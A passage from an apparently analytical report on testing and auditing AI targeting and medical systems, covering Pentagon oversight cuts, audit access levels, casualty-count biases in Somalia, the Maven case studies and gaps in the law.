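Kapusta and colleagues write that testers may be unable to complete a sufficient evaluation because the amount of data required can exceed what is feasible to collect. The framework does not set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of cases. Instead, the people responsible decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This allows for the differences between a logistics program and a weapon, but it also allows a commander in a hurry to accept a large risk. Putting the case for accepting the risk in writing would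 at least let a reviewer see that a test included only 30 wheelchair users or none.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether major systems work in realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who will use them. Congress created it in the 1980s to be independent of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46. In his memo, he described some of the office's work as redundant and presented the cut as a way to get equipment to troops faster.

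The armed services and developers still run their own tests of military AI, but the order reduced the number of people outside the services who can question a test plan. Such a person might ask why a target detector's test included no camouflage, or why nobody repeated the test after an update. Kapusta and colleagues write that the department must field AI faster than it has in the past to remain competitive. Faster fielding also strains testing, because there are more versions to test and each needs enough test cases, correct answers for those cases, and someone with time to check both.

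## What audits and casualty records can establish

Testers measure a system's error rate before anyone relies on it. Auditors examine a system that may already be in use, including its data, its design, the decisions people made with it and what happened to those affected. Obermeyer's team audited software already used to choose patients for extra care. But audits require access and good records, and armies provide little of either.

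### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. One with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal numbers and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use these terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much.

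An auditor can prove that a fault exists from a system's outputs alone. The researchers who changed one detail in a patient's case used only outputs to show that chatbots recommended more scans for richer patients. But auditors can't rule faults out this way, because nobody can try every possible input, and they can seldom identify a fault's cause. A developer who knows the auditor's questions can also correct only those answers and leave the fault in place. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since the outputs show how the actual system behaves. This is compatible with Casper's view, which concerns how much more an auditor could learn with more access.

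An auditor with access to training data can quickly answer a question that thousands of queries might not settle. Anyone allowed to read the list of known militants used to train Lavender could have checked it for civil defence workers without running the software. An auditor with access to the model itself can calculate which small changes to an image would confuse it most, instead of trying camouflage patterns one by one.

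To find out how people used a model's output, an auditor needs records of real decisions, because the model and its data don't show this. The records need to include the score, the threshold in force that day, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided. The table applies this to a system like Lavender.

| What the auditor can see | A question it could answer | A question it would leave open |
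|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Does changing phones often raise a person's rating? | Which training examples caused this? |
| Model and training data | Did the list of known militants include civil defence workers? | Did officers check the names it produced? |
| Records of decisions | How often did officers reject a name, and at what threshold? | Were the people who died fighters? |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete view of a complex AI system, because developers know its internals while outsiders often see failures that never appeared in testing. Knowledge is even more scattered in targeting, where a contractor knows the software, the army knows which strikes it carried out, and sometimes only relatives and neighbours know who died.

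### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even complete records cannot show what would have happened to a patient without treatment. If software flags a patient for sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient recovers, the drugs may have worked or the patient may never have had sepsis.

The problem is worst when the decision itself can cause the death. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody can know whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited or withdrew life support or the patient had another fatal complication. Developers have often labelled such patients as unable to recover. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors limit or withdraw life support. If doctors then withdraw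 treatment because the model predicts death, the patient dies and the record appears to confirm the prediction.

In earlier research, three to five experts had read each of these patients' case summaries and independently estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. Shen and colleagues used those estimates to check the models' predictions for the 1,429. Models that ranked the other patients about equally well could give substantially different predictions for this group, so an audit limited to known outcomes would have missed the difference. The estimates are informed guesses, and the experts may share the pessimism that led to the original decisions.

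An army that kills people without finding out who they were has the same gap in its records. Suppose it strikes 100 people whom software flagged as fighters. Investigators later establish that 50 were fighters and 10 were civilians, but can't determine the status of the other 40.

| How the army treats the 40 | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| Counts them all as fighters | 90% |
| Leaves them out | 83% |
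| Counts them all as civilians | 50% |

The true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Leaving out the unknown cases gives the right answer only if they resemble the known ones.

If the army presumes that the unidentified dead were fighters, its measured precision also depends on how hard it looks. Let *q* be the true precision and *v* the share of dead civilians whom investigators identify as civilians. Then

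measured precision = 1 − *v*(1 − *q*)

If 70% of the people an army killed were combatants, but it identifies only half of the civilians it killed, it will report a precision of 85%. If it identifies one in ten, it will report 97%. An army could therefore raise its reported precision by investigating less.

There is some evidence that the US military has made this presumption. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. Together with remarks by a former special operations commander, the document suggested that the command might be counting every military-aged man it killed as a combatant. This isn't proof, but the US has confirmed killing only five civilians in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US action there has killed between 91 and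 167.

Armies could fill part of the gap by having an independent team review the files of the dead, as Shen's experts did for patients. They could also follow up people they had approved as targets but did not strike because of cloud. Cloud is unrelated to whether someone is a fighter, so these people should be fairly representative of the targets approved in that area. Follow-up would not give a representative sample if it covered people whose strikes a commander cancelled because of doubts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this kind of selection as the central difficulty, since a decision-maker may act on information missing from the recorded data.

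### Maven in Somalia

Outsiders can count deaths even without access to the software or the strike files. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published a study of what happened after Maven's image recognition was introduced in Somalia (Shabibi, 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*). Airwars' version, *Maven's dawn*, dates the introduction to December 2017, based on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those from the two years after. The table uses the counts in Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

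| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher death rate per strike, but the evidence that the underlying risk rose is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With counts this small, chance could easily produce the difference between the two rates.

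The comparison also can't separate Maven's effects from those of a change in US policy. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi, who reports these changes, writes that it is "nigh impossible" to find AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

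A better design would divide the four years into three periods: strict rules, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. The middle period would help show the effect of the looser rules alone. But it lasted only about nine months and may contain too few strikes to be informative.

Another organisation gathered most of the records from before 2019, so some of the change could come from differences in recording. The study's minimum counts total 104 deaths in four years, more than the low estimate of 91 in Airwars' archive for the whole campaign. The archive's estimate covers only declared or likely US actions for which Airwars judged the reporting fair or the US confirmed the deaths, so the study probably used a wider set of reports.

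The study is more useful for assessing claims that Maven protects civilians. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". If early Maven greatly reduced the harm from each strike, looser rules must have cancelled the benefit, which is possible but not supported by the figures. The figures also concern software from 2017 to 2019, which Manson reports had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain. That accuracy rate may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

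### A vehicle in Barisha and a car in al-Qaim

Unlike casualty totals, individual cases can show how a death happened. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home in the vehicle with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

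This would have counted as a success in a detection test, because there really was a vehicle. The disastrous error was judging the vehicle to be a threat, and it is not publicly known whether the software contributed to that judgement or the commander inferred it. Better detection can therefore lead to civilian deaths if it identifies more objects to attack without providing better information about who is inside them.

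The case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi shows how little the military's own records may contain. Al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died on the night of 2 February 2024 when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him in al-Qaim, Iraq. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and the Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies al-Rawi as that civilian. His family received a condolence letter that did not explain the strike.

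Soon after the attacks, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms helped to identify the targets. When Airwars later asked about al-Rawi, a command spokesperson said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. The first statement is therefore very weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that none examined the technology used to choose the target.

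Al-Rawi may have been a bystander at a strike on the right car, or the car may have been the wrong target. To determine which, an auditor would need to know what the software flagged, how it labelled the object and who confirmed the label. Keeping that information should not be hard, because the US agency that runs Maven's image recognition already attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products, and officers could copy it into the strike file.

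Outside records also have gaps. Airwars's *Civilian Casualties* archive counts some of the people who reportedly died in al-Qaim only in its maximum estimate. Giving a range at least shows the uncertainty that a presumption about the dead would hide.

### Fewer people to count the dead

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and investigate civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. An evaluation by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that seven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the other four were partly complete. That month, senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army had stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025, and many staff had left. None of the 11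 objectives was complete by the plan's deadline.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with a civilian-casualty policy that federal law requires it to have. The Joint Staff disputed parts of this and said the department still met its legal duties. Slow hiring and weak supervision had already delayed the plan, so the new leadership is not entirely to blame.

The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires the Pentagon to run, went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites officials who said the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike, whose official findings are still unreleased. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help staff read faster, but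 it can't supply missing interviews and site visits. In May 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander overseeing the war in Iran had said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The abandoned database could have helped corroborate those reports.

The Pentagon still publishes an annual report on civilian casualties, which few other militaries do. For 2025 it accepted killing 153 civilians in three incidents in Yemen, including 80 at a port and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during the same campaign. The two counts can be close when they cover the same incident, as at the port, where Airwars recorded at least 84 deaths. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to concern incidents the Pentagon does not accept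 at all. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military, so even the official count depends partly on outsiders.

### Who has to check what

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but reviews its weapons under its own policy. The article does not set a maximum error rate, prescribe a review procedure or require states to publish the results. It is also unclear whether the article covers software like Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons. A state could reasonably treat such software as part of a method of warfare, and would then have to consider how officers use the output as well as what the software can do.

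US procurement rules leave a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical targeting program under the Pentagon's pathway for buying software. The program's manager would have to follow the department's general policy on responsible AI, but the pathway has no fixed check before full development begins to confirm that people can actually oversee the system.

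Civilian AI laws are more specific, and usually exclude armies. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It classes software that ranks emergency patients as high-risk. Developers of such systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

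For most of the listed uses, developers may assess their own compliance. Medical-device law is often stricter, because an outside body must assess all but the lowest-risk devices before they go on sale in the EU. In the United States, hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to. But US law does not count some decision-support software as a device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In the experiments on biased predictions, clinicians who could check the evidence still followed wrong advice, which gives reason to doubt this exemption. Reporting rules also work poorly for ranking errors, because these seldom look like the cause of a death.

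International rules on autonomous weapons may not close the military gap either. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing such rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The definition used in the talks covers systems that both select and strike targets. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, it would leave out target-identification systems such as Maven.

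### Secrecy and independent auditors

Armies have good reasons to keep much of this secret. An enemy that knew which calling patterns raised a person's rating would change its habits, and some records could expose informants. These are strong reasons to withhold a system's features, thresholds and known weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to withhold whether AI helped select a target two years ago or how many civilians died in the strike.

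Secrecy is also a reason to limit which people outside the chain of command see the records, but not to exclude them all. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to audit secret systems. Auditors can work at the developer's site under confidentiality agreements, or write tests on a mock model and dataset for the developer to run on the real ones. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments require independent audits in their contracts for advanced AI, with particularly strong requirements in health and defence. The auditors would give the full report to those responsible and publish a shortened version.

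Such audits would have limits. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the organisation under audit. They also warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

Some auditors already have security clearance. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists a February 2026 joint evaluation of how the geospatial agency has integrated Maven. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that parliamentary oversight bodies in six democracies can see classified material, but that the law generally bars them from examining particular operations in progress. That restriction is easier to defend during a campaign than afterwards, when an audit is less likely to endanger anyone.

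An auditor with access may still lack independence or influence. Just Security notes that the government abruptly dismissed the Pentagon's previous inspector general, and that his successor's earlier ties to the Trump administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. The 2026 report was still critical, but the Pentagon's policy chief rejected its call for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The inspector general can only recommend such changes and has little power to make the department adopt them.

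Publishing data would let outsiders apply pressure. The UK transplant service publishes data on its liver score, so patients and outside researchers could challenge how the score treats younger people. An army can't publish its target lists, but some time after a campaign it could publish how many strikes used AI, how many of the dead it had identified, and how many it had counted as fighters without checking.
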